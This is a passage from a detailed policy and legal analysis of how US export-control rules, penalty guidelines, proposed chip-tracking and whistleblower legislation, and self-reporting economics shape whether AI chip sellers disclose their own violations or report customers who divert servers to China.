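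BIS has published growth rates for disclosures but few totals. In fiscal year 2023 it received 80 percent more disclosures of serious violations than in the previous year, and 33 percent more reports from industry about other parties, according to The Volkov Law Group's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations*.

These increases are much larger than those BIS reported in September 2024, but the periods differ, and the later figure for tips counts only useful ones. An 80 percent rise alone doesn't show whether companies made 20 more disclosures or 200.

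In fiscal year 2025, the latest year with annual figures, BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions, imposed $108,070,105 in civil penalties and sent 455 warning letters. Its enforcement summary doesn't include the number of disclosures the agency received or how many of the actions and letters began with one, so the figures can't be used to update the old estimate that fewer than 3 percent of disclosures led to a fine.

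The year's penalties were uneven. If BIS counted Cadence's penalty in full, that one case made up 88 percent of the total, and the other 52 actions averaged about $245,000. BIS also issued more than eight warning letters for every completed action.

Practitioners' accounts are consistent with this. Pearce, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024), said the vast majority of disclosures ended in warning letters. He compared agents to fishermen who keep catching fish they don't want and are keen to get rid of them. A chip seller's disclosure about servers in China, however, is the kind of case agents would want to pursue.

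### No published case of a seller disclosing AI chip diversion

No published BIS settlement or NSD declination appears to involve a seller that disclosed its own violation after a customer diverted AI chips. Bosch knew its buyer was Huawei, and Exyte knew its buyer was SMIC. GlobalFoundries shipped to the firm its customer had named. The closest declination is Sigma-Aldrich's, in which an employee helped divert biochemical products.

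The closest example from the chip industry involves TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. In October 2024, TSMC reportedly stopped supplying a client after learning that chips it had made for that client were ending up in Huawei products. It then told the US and Taiwanese governments, according to a Bloomberg report described in PC Gamer's *Ex-AMD fab GlobalFoundries has been fined $500K*. The Bloomberg report relied on an unnamed source and does not establish whether TSMC was disclosing a possible violation of its own or only reporting its client.

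In the largest AI server case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder, executive vice president and director of Super Micro. BIS says its agents jointly led the investigation and does not mention a report from the company. The charges are unproven. If they are true, the scheme involved someone senior enough to influence whether Super Micro disclosed it.

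Chip sellers may have reported customers without the public knowing. A seller that broke no rule has nothing to settle, so its report would not lead to a published order. Other cases may still be open. GlobalFoundries settled 19 months after its first disclosure, and Bosch settled about 21 months after its last sale to Huawei. At that pace, if a server maker disclosed a diversion in early 2026, its settlement might not appear until late 2027.

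## Reporting a customer: tips, required reports and rewards for insiders

Suppose the server maker has broken no rule itself but discovers that its Japanese customer sent servers to China. It refuses the customer's next order and tells nobody. The refusal protects the server maker, but the customer can try another supplier, and OEE may never learn about the customer.

The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, suggests that a supplier's refusal to sell may achieve little. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to US authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported Nvidia chips after that date, and *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts their value at $787 million. The Justice Department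 is leading a criminal investigation into possible export control violations. Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted any chips, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he did not believe it had, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that the company had cut off Megaspeed, but a seller has to tell OEE itself if it wants OEE to act on the information or wants credit for helping.

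### What a tip can earn

In his memorandum of 18 April 2023, Axelrod said that if a company reported someone else's violation and BIS took enforcement action as a result, BIS would count the tip in the company's favour in any later case against it, even one about unrelated conduct. He also argued that companies had a competitive reason to report, since an exporter that gives up a sale to obey the rules loses business to a rival that makes the sale anyway.

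The credit falls under exceptional cooperation, one of the mitigating factors in the penalty guidelines. When BIS rewrote the guidelines in September 2024, it added a question about whether the company had previously disclosed others' conduct and whether that disclosure led OEE to take enforcement action. BIS said it wanted to give companies an incentive to report wrongdoing by others.

Two older questions under the same factor are slightly easier for a company to satisfy. OEE can ask whether the company gave substantial help in an investigation of someone else, and whether it made "substantial voluntary efforts" to inform federal law enforcement about export violations. The guidelines list tips that led to enforcement as an example of such efforts, not a requirement. A server maker that gave the FBI a detailed file on its customer could therefore ask for credit even if no case followed,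 though it would be harder to argue that its cooperation was exceptional.

#### A credit of unknown size

The guidelines list these questions as things OEE "may consider", but no longer specify a percentage reduction. Until September 2024, exceptional cooperation generally earned a reduction of 25 to 40 percent if the company had not disclosed its own violation. The guidelines set no percentage for cooperation by companies that had. On large sales, the reduction applied to a base penalty that was small relative to the sale. For an undisclosed, non-egregious violation on a $10 million sale, the base penalty was $250,000, so the reduction would have saved the company between $62,500 and $100,000.

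The ceiling for the same violation is now $10 million. If OEE reduced the penalty by 25 percent for a past tip, the company would save up to $2.5 million. A tip may be worth much more than before, but a company can no longer calculate how much, and OEE could decide that aggravating factors cancel out the reduction.

#### Waiting for BIS to act

The tipster also has little control over whether BIS brings a case. OEE may already know about the customer, lack the staff to pursue the case, or find that the customer was a shell company that has since closed.

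Even a successful tip may not count under the question BIS added in 2024, which refers to "enforcement action by OEE." The obvious way to stop a foreign company that diverts chips is to put it on the Entity List, but an interagency committee, not OEE, makes that decision, and it's unclear from the question whether a listing counts. A company whose tip led only to a listing might have to rely on the older question about voluntary efforts.

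The credit for reporting a customer helps only a company that faces a penalty, so it is worth more to a company that expects to break the rules again than to the careful sellers whose tips are likely to be most reliable. The BIS guidelines include no immediate benefit, such as faster licences, for reporting a customer.

A company also cannot expect credit for an anonymous tip. Withholding its name can protect it from the customer, but the company would then struggle to prove years later that it supplied the information.

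### The gap in the rule on silence

BIS treats a deliberate decision not to disclose as an aggravating factor, but only when a firm uncovers a significant apparent violation "that it has committed". If the Japanese customer secretly resells its servers, that resale is the customer's violation, so the server maker's silence about it doesn't raise any later penalty under this factor.

BIS probably intended the limit, because it used nearly the same words in section 764.5, in the penalty guidelines and in its explanation of the rule. A wider rule would also fit badly with the EAR's statement that a person who learns of a violation "may notify" OEE, because companies would then risk a higher penalty for not making a report that the EAR treat as optional.

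However, BIS penalises silence mainly because the government can respond in ways a company can't, and that reason applies just as well to a customer's violation. Whether the server maker was an accomplice or a victim, the government can investigate the Japanese customer and warn other suppliers.

#### When the violation becomes the seller's own

Another shipment can change the seller's position. Suppose the server maker learns that its customer diverted the first batch. If it ships nothing more and provides no support, it can stay silent without triggering the aggravating factor. If its sales manager then releases a second batch, the company has probably broken section 764.2(e). Once its compliance staff discover the shipment, a decision not to disclose it counts against the company.

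The seller's original sale is a harder case. If the customer intended all along to send the servers to China, that sale may itself have been an unlicensed export. But if the seller checked the customer properly, the violation may not have involved recklessness or anything else that would make it significant, so failing to report it should not trigger the aggravating factor. BIS might respond that a violation that puts AI servers in China is significant regardless of the seller's state of mind.

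The server maker's argument would be much weaker if it had ignored a serious red flag before the sale, because that can amount to recklessness, which would make its own violation significant. Sellers with the strongest reason to report a customer therefore often have a violation of their own to disclose.

#### Why a tip is a poor substitute for a self-disclosure

If the server maker reported only the customer after the sales manager's second shipment, OEE would probably ask for the server maker's emails and invoices, or find copies in the customer's files. By then OEE would have an open inquiry and information from another source, so the server maker could no longer earn disclosure credit for its own shipment.

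The server maker should instead disclose both matters at once. It loses no confidentiality, because a full self-disclosure must identify everyone involved in the violation, including the customer. It may also earn cooperation credit for helping OEE investigate the others.

An innocent seller also takes a risk by reporting its customer. It has to show OEE what it sold, when, and what warnings it received, and OEE may not agree that all the warnings were harmless. Having lawyers review the sales first reduces this risk, but if the review takes months, the servers may be gone before OEE hears about them.

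### What the tip figures show

BIS has announced two increases in industry tips, both smaller than the increases in serious self-disclosures announced at the same time. In fiscal year 2023, reports about other parties rose by 33 percent and serious self-disclosures by 80 percent. By September 2024, BIS was reporting a rise of nearly 20 percent in tips that produced useful leads and nearly 30 percent in serious self-disclosures.

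That is what one would expect if companies respond to penalties for silence, since those penalties are for failing to self-disclose, not for failing to send tips. But the evidence is thin. BIS gave no totals and measured the two increases differently.

The figures do not show how many tips concerned AI chips or how many came from the suspect's own supplier. A company that loses a sale to an unscrupulous rival gains from reporting it, while a supplier that reports its customer may lose an account. An increase in tips from rivals would therefore be weak evidence that chip sellers report their own customers.

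### Reports that chip sellers already have to make

#### Licences, corrections and foundries

A seller must sometimes report, for example to correct a statement in a licence application. BIS can also write reporting conditions into a licence, such as a requirement to confirm delivery, and breaking a condition is a violation.

Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that a logic chip made with an advanced process is a restricted AI chip unless the foundry or packaging company can show otherwise. For some designers, a foundry can do so only if the designer provides information about its business, which the foundry must then report to BIS. BIS wrote the rule to stop designers from ordering AI chips for a barred company under a false description, as TSMC's client allegedly did for Huawei.

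In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed some of the ways to overcome this presumption for designers in places where AI chips need a licence. The bureau said the change would give the government oversight of companies that seek to use advanced chip production in third countries.

#### The November 2026 rule

The same rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, but this leads to a report only in certain situations.

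A seller that applies for a licence under the new data-centre control tells BIS about the customer. If the seller turns the order down instead, it files no application, and the customer can go to another seller and describe its plans more carefully. Commerce could have closed this gap by requiring sellers to report orders they refuse because of the control, much as it asks selected companies to do for particular suspects through Project Guardian requests.

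The rule requires reports for some sales that need no licence, namely those to US-headquartered companies in the five higher-risk countries. Sellers report the transactions, not any suspicions about them, but the reports may still give a seller a reason to contact BIS later. For example, a seller that has told BIS that a batch of servers is in a certain data centre in Malaysia may have to correct that statement if it learns that the servers have moved.

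Each new routine report could therefore widen the range of diversions a seller has to reveal. Much would still remain outside that range, including the case of the Japanese customer. Japan is not one of the five countries, the server maker needed no licence for the sale, and it may never have told BIS anything beyond what was in its export filing.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until about 18 January 2027. Sellers could ask in their comments what they should do after refusing a sale because due diligence made them suspicious of the customer. The rule also lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list, which would extend the reporting conditions to more data centres.

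### The Chip Security Act's proposed duty to report diversion

Congress may soon go further. The Chip Security Act would require location verification for advanced chips and make chipmakers report potential diversion to restricted parties, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the bill.

As introduced in May 2025, the bill would require anyone licensed or otherwise authorised to export a covered chip to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that the chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a user other than the one in their application, or had been tampered with. Unlike a tip, this report would be compulsory, even for a seller that had done nothing wrong.

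#### Which sales the duty would cover

How much the reporting duty covers depends on its wording on licences. The original bill compared a chip's location and user with those in a licence application. The server maker filed no application for its sale to Japan, so it might have had nothing to report under that text, even if its tracking system showed the servers in Shenzhen. A duty covering every exported chip would reach this case, but one limited to licensed sales would miss some of the countries through which a smuggler is most likely to buy, because sellers do not need licences for them.

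Congress would also have to decide how much evidence a seller needs before it must report a customer. "Credible information" seems to be a lower standard than knowledge, so a seller might have to report a convincing email from a customer's employee before it was sure of the facts. General awareness that smuggling happens would presumably not be enough, because a duty to report needs facts about an identifiable chip or buyer. Huang, for example, told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's chips sometimes reach China inside computers, but CBS News reported that he also expressed "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers were not sending them there.

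#### How tracking would change the incentive

The bill's two duties would reinforce each other. A seller now has some reason not to track its chips after delivery, because it may learn things that force it to turn away business. The bill would make that knowledge harder to avoid by requiring the chips to have a mechanism that helps verify whether someone has diverted them.

This mechanism need not be built into the chip. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) writes that the version of the bill approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee also allows periodic inspections at the customer's site. She objects that a customer who knew when the inspectors were coming could hide the fact that machines were missing, and that the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but both objections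 follow from the text she quotes. Surprise inspections would give a seller better information to report.

The bill's text has also changed in Congress. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have given the department 270 days to propose regulations and allowed mechanisms to vary by region and company according to the risk of diversion. A designer might then have to track chips sent to Malaysia more closely than those sent to Germany.

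On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). If the software showed that a customer's processors had moved to China, Nvidia would find it hard to argue that it did not know. Whether Nvidia then had to tell BIS would depend on what it had previously told the agency and on the final wording of the Act.

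#### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July it was due to join two other chip bills in an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026, reproduced by the Office of Senator Banks).

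On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described Scott's approval as the last one needed to attach the bills, and expected the text of the defence package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law. As of 5 December, however, the Act still imposed no duty on sellers, and its reporting clause might have been changed or dropped.

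If it has, companies will need to know how BIS treats a compulsory report when it sets a penalty. The guidelines describe a voluntary self-disclosure as "self-initiated". A seller that reports diversion because the Act requires it, and thereby reveals its own violation, may have to argue that it still deserves the lower base penalty. Congress or BIS could settle this by stating that companies keep disclosure credit if they promptly make the required report. Otherwise, companies might file brief reports that chips are missing and be reluctant to explain what happened.

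### Rewards for insiders

Employees of a chip seller or its customer may learn of a diversion before either company's lawyers do. BIS's tip credit is of little use to them because they are unlikely to face a corporate penalty. Two existing federal programmes offer them money in some cases, and a bill would create a similar programme for export controls.

| Programme | Main coverage | Possible award | Status |
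|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury Department | Money laundering and sanctions violations | 10 to 30 percent of penalties collected | In force |
| Justice Department pilot | Listed corporate crimes, including sanctions offences and trade fraud | Up to 30 percent of the first $100 million forfeited | Began in August 2024 |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Export control violations | 10 to 30 percent of penalties collected | Passed by the Senate, not yet law |

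#### Treasury and Justice Department awards

The Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network pays people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million for money laundering or sanctions violations. The Treasury, Justice and Commerce Departments said in their 2023 compliance note that the network can also pay for information that leads to a "related action", which could include an export control case.

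An insider at the server maker could therefore qualify if the diversion also involved, for example, a bank that laundered the payments and paid a penalty for it. If the only violation was an unlicensed shipment of servers, the BIS penalty might have no related Treasury case. The insider would take a serious professional risk without knowing whether the programme covered the conduct.

The Justice Department's pilot programme has a similar limit. In May 2025 the department widened it to cover sanctions offences and trade and customs fraud, among other subjects, but did not name export controls separately. Chip smuggling often involves false customs paperwork, so the programme may cover some cases. An award also requires a forfeiture to the government of more than $1 million, so an insider gets nothing from a case that ends with only a BIS fine.

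#### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would amend ECRA to create awards and legal protection for export control whistleblowers. Someone who voluntarily gave BIS original information leading to a qualifying case would receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). That law firm represents whistleblowers and would gain business from the programme, but it is right that existing programmes leave a gap.

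The Senate passed its version by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. The House received it the next day and held it at the desk, the last step that CongressDocket lists. In April, a House committee had approved a separate version by 43 votes to 1, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Few members seem to object to the bill, but it was not among the three chip bills that Faisal expected in the defence package.

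An insider whose information led to Applied Materials' $252.5 million penalty would have received an award of between $25 million and $76 million. If the server maker paid the maximum penalty of $20 million for its $10 million sale, the award would be $2 million to $6 million, which is more than a warehouse supervisor is likely to earn in a career.

IAPS's *Issue Brief*, which supports the bill, expects the programme to pay for itself because the awards come out of penalties that BIS might not otherwise have collected. It cites the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which has helped generate over $6 billion in penalties in the past decade. The comparison is encouraging, but securities regulators often deal with listed companies that can pay. A smuggler's front company in Southeast Asia may have no money within reach of a US agency, and if BIS collects nothing, an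 informant entitled to 30 percent of the penalty would receive nothing.

The programme would therefore work best against solvent companies, including chip designers, server makers and large distributors. An employee of the Japanese customer who saw servers being repacked for Shenzhen would have a better chance of an award if he could also show that someone at the server maker knew about it. This incentive might bring out the evidence BIS needs, but it would also give insiders a reason to look for a wealthy company to blame.

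Joint settlements could reduce an insider's award. BIS credited half of Cadence's $95.3 million penalty because the company had paid that amount to the Justice Department. If an award depended only on what BIS collected, the insider would have received half as much. Congress could avoid this by counting money paid in related criminal cases.

### How awards press an employer to report first

An award makes it riskier for an employer to delay disclosure. Suppose a warehouse supervisor tells the server maker's compliance officer about the second batch, and managers spend three months debating whether to disclose it. If the supervisor goes to OEE in the meantime and OEE opens an inquiry, the company can no longer get the lower base penalty. In an egregious case on a $10 million sale, that raises the maximum base penalty from $10 million to $20 million.

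The Justice Department gives a company up to 120 days to disclose after an internal report, but BIS offers no similar grace period. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give more employees reason to go to BIS, so companies would need to send their brief initial notification within days.

Freight clerks, repair technicians, former sales staff and the customer's own employees may also hold part of the evidence, so a company would have to worry about more people than the supervisor. Managers who might once have trusted a few colleagues to keep a secret would have to assume that one of them was considering reporting it for the award.

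A company can reduce this pressure by answering internal reports quickly and disclosing serious violations, because employees who see their employer act have less reason to go elsewhere. It cannot remove the pressure by silencing its staff. The securities programme encourages employees to report internally first. If they then go to the regulator within 120 days, the date of their internal report can count as the date of their tip when awards are decided. The regulator may also pay more to people who used their employer's own reporting system. BIS could adopt the same terms so that employees would not have to choose between helping their company and getting an award.

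The pressure to report first is much weaker when only the customer has broken the rules. If the Japanese customer's employee reports the diversion before the server maker does, the server maker loses its chance at a tip credit of unknown size, but it faces no higher penalty, because it has committed no violation. Awards for insiders would therefore do more to make companies disclose their own violations than to make them report their customers.

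Information about the customer might still reach BIS another way. The programme would reward individuals, so the server maker's compliance manager could in principle report the customer and receive an award even if the company preferred not to report. BIS would need rules for such cases because compliance staff learn about suspicious customers through their work. If they could profit by going to BIS first, their employers might share less information with them.

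### Objections to more reporting

#### Accusing the wrong customer

Many of BIS's red flags also apply to honest businesses. A legitimate data centre, for example, may be new, buy large numbers of chips and refuse to name its users because it promised them confidentiality. If its supplier reports it, the data centre may lose orders or face an inquiry without knowing why. A competitor could also make a malicious report.

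OEE still has to investigate before it can impose a penalty, and anyone who knowingly gives it false information commits a violation. These protections help less if the customer loses business during the investigation. A seller can limit the damage by asking the customer about the problem first, unless doing so would give a smuggler time to move the goods. The seller should also report what it observed, such as a mismatch between the servers ordered and the electricity available, without declaring the customer guilty.

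#### Losing the customer

A seller that reports a suspected smuggler may not regret losing the account, since it probably could not lawfully have filled further orders. The larger commercial risk is that honest customers who hear about the report may decide that their own orders might end up in a government file, and prefer a supplier that asks fewer questions.

The law offers some confidentiality. ECRA generally exempts evidence from investigations from disclosure under public-records requests. If a case goes to a hearing, BIS's procedures let the judge limit the release of material sensitive for business or investigative reasons and accept a summary without the sensitive details. However, a customer with only one supplier will probably guess who reported it. A reporting duty that applied to every seller would help, because customers could not escape it by changing suppliers, and a seller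 could explain that it was required to report.

#### Foreign blocking and privacy laws

A seller's best evidence may be in a country that restricts sending it to US investigators. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. European privacy law restricts transfers of personal data, which could include a customer's emails or the names of its technicians. The EU's blocking statute targets listed US measures on Cuba and Iran, not the chip controls, so it is less of an obstacle than its name suggests.

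These laws affect some reports much more than others. The server maker can usually report the customer's company name, the serial numbers and the delivery address from sales records it keeps in California, but it may need local advice before it sends OEE a Chinese employee's messages. Sellers can also reserve the right in their contracts to share transaction records with export authorities. Such a clause settles disputes about commercial confidentiality but does not override a foreign statute.

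The conflict would worsen if the Chip Security Act made reports compulsory. The United States could then penalise a company for withholding information that China could penalise it for sending. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring only basic facts about the chip and the transaction, and leaving OEE to seek the rest through other means.

#### Too many reports

If not reporting a customer becomes risky, companies may report every oddity to protect themselves. For example, US banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, far more than investigators could follow up individually. OEE is small and already has more cases than it can handle, so a hundred reports about new data centres with poor websites could cause it to miss the one about a data centre with no electricity.

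Banks also have protections that chip sellers lack. Federal law shields banks from civil liability for filing these reports and forbids them to tell the customer. If Congress wants chip companies to report on customers in the same way, it would be fair to give them similar protection. Congress could also limit the number of reports by requiring specific evidence about identified chips.

Sellers already fail to act on some of the warnings they get. Several of Bosch's suppliers told it that its sales to Huawei might be unlawful, but the sales continued for four years. If one of those suppliers had also written to OEE, the sales might have ended sooner. One such letter would have been more useful than a long list of customers whose only warning sign was their age.

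## Whether disclosure pays for a chip seller

The server maker's senior managers have now read the internal report on the second batch. As far as they can tell, the government knows nothing about it. If they disclose, the company will probably pay a fine, but if they stay silent, it may pay nothing or it may pay much more in a few years.

### The economics of self-reporting

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives a simple model of the choice between reporting an offence and staying silent. An authority charges a known penalty, r, to anyone who reports an offence. It checks everyone else with probability p and charges the offenders it catches a larger penalty, s. Staying silent therefore costs an offender p × s on average, and an offender who cares only about the average will report if r is no larger than that.

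An enforcement authority can gain by offering a lower penalty to offenders who report themselves. Suppose the penalty is $10 million and the authority catches one offender in four, so that an offence costs $2.5 million on average. If the authority accepts $2.5 million from anyone who reports, people have as much reason as before to obey the law, but the authority no longer has to search for those who come forward. Offenders who dislike risk also gain, because they pay a known amount instead of risking the full $10 million.

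The discount needed to make reporting worthwhile depends on the odds of detection. It is 75 percent if the authority catches one offender in four, and 50 percent if it catches half of them. BIS halves the ceiling on the base penalty for every company that discloses, however well hidden the violation was. On this reasoning, the discount is about right for violations BIS would find half the time and too small for those it would rarely find. Kaplow and Shavell thought discounts were commonly too small, because they were often modest even when the chance of punishment was well below 100 percent.

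In their model, the person who commits the offence also decides whether to report it. In a company, one employee may break the law while others decide how hard to look for violations. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, examined this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). As she restates the argument in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2012), US law traditionally held a company liable for its employees' crimes on the job even if it had tried to prevent them and had reported them. Searching for wrongdoing discouraged employees from breaking the law because they were more likely to be caught, but it also made the company more likely to be punished, so the company could be better off not looking.

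Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, proposed high penalties, reduced for companies that monitor their staff and report the misconduct they find. A company that did everything right would still pay a substantial sum, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. In an interview with Corporate Crime Reporter (*NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*), Arlen said that such a company would escape criminal liability but face civil penalties.

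Exporters now have something similar when NSD declines to prosecute and BIS imposes a fine, but the size of the penalty reductions still matters. Arlen found the reductions in the Sentencing Guidelines too small, especially for large companies whose managers were involved in the crime. Such cases are often the hardest for the government to find by itself. She also cited evidence that crimes at listed companies lasted as long after the Guidelines took effect as before. BIS's penalty guidelines have a similar weakness, because a manager's involvement can make a case egregious and so increase the fine for a company that discloses it.

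### The break-even odds on a $10 million sale

A company that considers only fines should disclose a violation if it thinks the chance of detection is higher than the break-even probability. That probability is the fine it would expect after disclosing divided by the fine it would expect if caught without disclosing.

The table applies this rule to the server maker's $10 million sale, using the ceilings on the base penalty as stand-ins for the fines.

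| How OEE would see the case | Ceiling after disclosure | Ceiling if BIS finds it | Break-even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious either way | $5 million | $10 million | 50% |
| Egregious either way | $10 million | $20 million | 50% |
| Egregious only if the company stays silent | $5 million | $20 million | 25% |
| Egregious only if the company discloses | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |

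The third row could apply to the seller that misread a corporate chart. Its mistake may not be egregious, but it could become so if managers discover and hide it.

The last row is a problem for the server maker. Investigators might find the shipping records but never learn that the sales manager knew about the first diversion. A full disclosure would have to include the emails that prove it. If the case is egregious only because of those emails, disclosure saves nothing on the fine, even if BIS is certain to find the shipment.

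The odds of detection in the table cover the whole limitation period, currently five years. A steady 13 percent chance of detection each year gives about 50 percent over five years, and just under 6 percent a year gives 25 percent. According to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*, Peters told Congress he supported a longer period. If it were ten years, a steady 13 percent annual chance would give 75 percent. The annual chance probably falls as records disappear, but employees may talk more freely after they leave.

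Fines after disclosure are also less certain than the table implies. If, in the first row's scenario, OEE fined only half of the companies that disclosed but every company it caught without a disclosure, disclosing would cost $2.5 million on average and the break-even odds would drop to 25 percent. BIS closes most disclosures without a fine, but nobody has published the share for disclosures about advanced chips sent to China.

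### How likely the government is to find out

No agency publishes the odds of detection, so a company has to estimate them from what is known about enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the average load at 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. An agent who divided a 250-day working year equally among those 45 matters would have less than six days for each.

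BIS also checks foreign customers, either before it grants a licence or after a shipment. It made more than 1,400 of these end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, according to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). BIS processed over 45,000 licence applications in 2024, or about 32 for every check. Many more exports needed no licence, including sales like the server maker's to Japan, so BIS would have had no application to prompt a check before those shipments.

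BIS can choose which customers to check, so a suspicious data centre is much more likely to be checked than an ordinary buyer. However, the Commerce Department's inspector general found weaknesses in how BIS identified high-risk shipments, recorded the results of checks and completed enforcement actions against potential violators (Commerce OIG, 2026). The audit covered controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. It did not cover AI chips, but BIS would need to do the same things well to catch people diverting them.

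#### Staff and money

The government's capacity to enforce export controls has recently both shrunk and grown. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million in emergency funding from BIS. *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, in Washington Trade & Tariff Letter, reports that senators put this at 10.5 percent of the agency's budget. The enforcement budget has since grown from $87 million in fiscal year 2025 to $122 million in 2026.

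Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, asked Congress to raise funding to $301 million in 2027. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), he said this would increase the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. He thought the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". According to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, the request includes 290 more agents and 57 staff to work on leads and prosecutions.

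BIS requested $303 million for the whole agency for 2026, but its budget that year was $235 million, so a company should not treat a budget request as money already spent. New agents also take time to become useful, and BIS has fewer people to train them. Troutman Pepper Locke reported that BIS had lost nearly all of its most experienced senior staff within a year. Timura and Toussaint (2026), lawyers at Gibson Dunn, wrote in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that departing officials had taken specialist knowledge with them.

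#### People who already know

Banks can help BIS find violations. They report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department, and Axelrod recalled on a panel covered by Kharon that BIS had worked with the department on special terms for banks to use when they suspected an export violation.

For the server maker, the number of people who know about the second batch may matter more than the number of agents at OEE. Suppose ten people have good evidence of it and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it within five years. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 40 percent. If a whistleblower award raised each person's chance to 10 percent, the chance of at least one report would rise to 65 percent, which could by itself take a company past the 50 percent break-even point.

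Peters told Congress that BIS had focused on the cases likely to deter others most. Diverting AI servers is an obvious example, so a company that does it probably faces higher odds of being caught than the average violator. Whether those odds exceed 25 or 50 percent depends on facts that perhaps only the company knows, such as who saw the emails.

### What the fines leave out

#### Criminal exposure

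The server maker risks a conviction as well as a fine, and it can get the Justice Department's best terms only if it discloses. But without the company's help, prosecutors might never learn of the crime or be able to prove it.

A careless seller with no sign of wilfulness has much less to gain from a declination, but it should still check the evidence before concluding that the case is only civil.

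#### The loss of export privileges

A small chance of a denial order can outweigh the fine. Suppose the server maker stays silent, is caught, and then faces a 10 percent chance of an order that would cost it $200 million in lost business. That adds $20 million to the average cost of being caught. In an egregious case, the break-even odds of being caught fall from 50 to 25 percent, because disclosure costs $10 million and being caught now costs an average of $40 million.

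If a company that disclosed still faced a 2 percent chance of the same order, the break-even odds would be 35 percent. These percentages are illustrative. Seagate and Applied Materials did not disclose, and BIS suspended the denial orders in both settlements, so 10 percent may be too high for a large company that is willing to settle.

#### Investigation costs

A company that discloses a significant violation has to pay for a full review, while a silent company pays for one only if the government investigates. If the review costs $3 million, a non-egregious case costs $8 million with disclosure and $13 million if the company stays silent and is caught. The break-even chance of being caught therefore rises from 50 to 62 percent.

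Review costs matter far more for small violations. On a $500,000 sale, the same review would raise the break-even odds to 93 percent. BIS's short form avoids much of this cost for minor mistakes, but a small sale of AI servers may still count as a significant violation.

#### Lost sales and support

The server maker has to stop supplying servers that it knows its customer will divert, whether or not it tells BIS, so it should not count the lost orders as a cost of disclosure. Staying silent saves those sales only if the company keeps breaking the law, and every new shipment adds to the penalty it may face.

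Vinson & Elkins warn that a company that stays silent may also be stuck later with servers it cannot lawfully touch unless it asks BIS for permission, which would reveal the violation.

#### Lawsuits

A listed company may have to tell investors that it has disclosed a serious violation to the government, and shareholders may sue if the share price falls. They could also sue if the government discovered the violation itself, and could then allege that managers hid it. A customer might claim that the seller accused it falsely or broke a confidentiality agreement. These risks are hard to estimate, but they give a company good reason to disclose only facts it can document.

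#### Leads for investigators

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority does not examine anyone who reports. OEE does examine them in significant cases, and may find violations that the company missed. If the five-year review turns up another $10 million sale with similar facts, the penalty ceiling after disclosure doubles. The ceiling also doubles if BIS finds both sales without a disclosure, so disclosure becomes less attractive only if BIS was less likely to find the second sale than the first.

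Managers may also have personal reasons not to give investigators leads. A declination protects the company but not a vice-president who encouraged the sale. If that vice-president helps decide whether to disclose, the company may stay silent even when disclosure would save it money. A board can reduce this risk by leaving the decision to directors who had no part in the sale.

### How the answer differs between sellers

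#### A chip designer two sales away

A designer that sold chips to the server maker may learn of the diversion from a journalist or from its own software. If the designer broke no rule, it has no violation to disclose and no fine to reduce. It can only send OEE a tip, which may earn it credit if it later breaks the rules.

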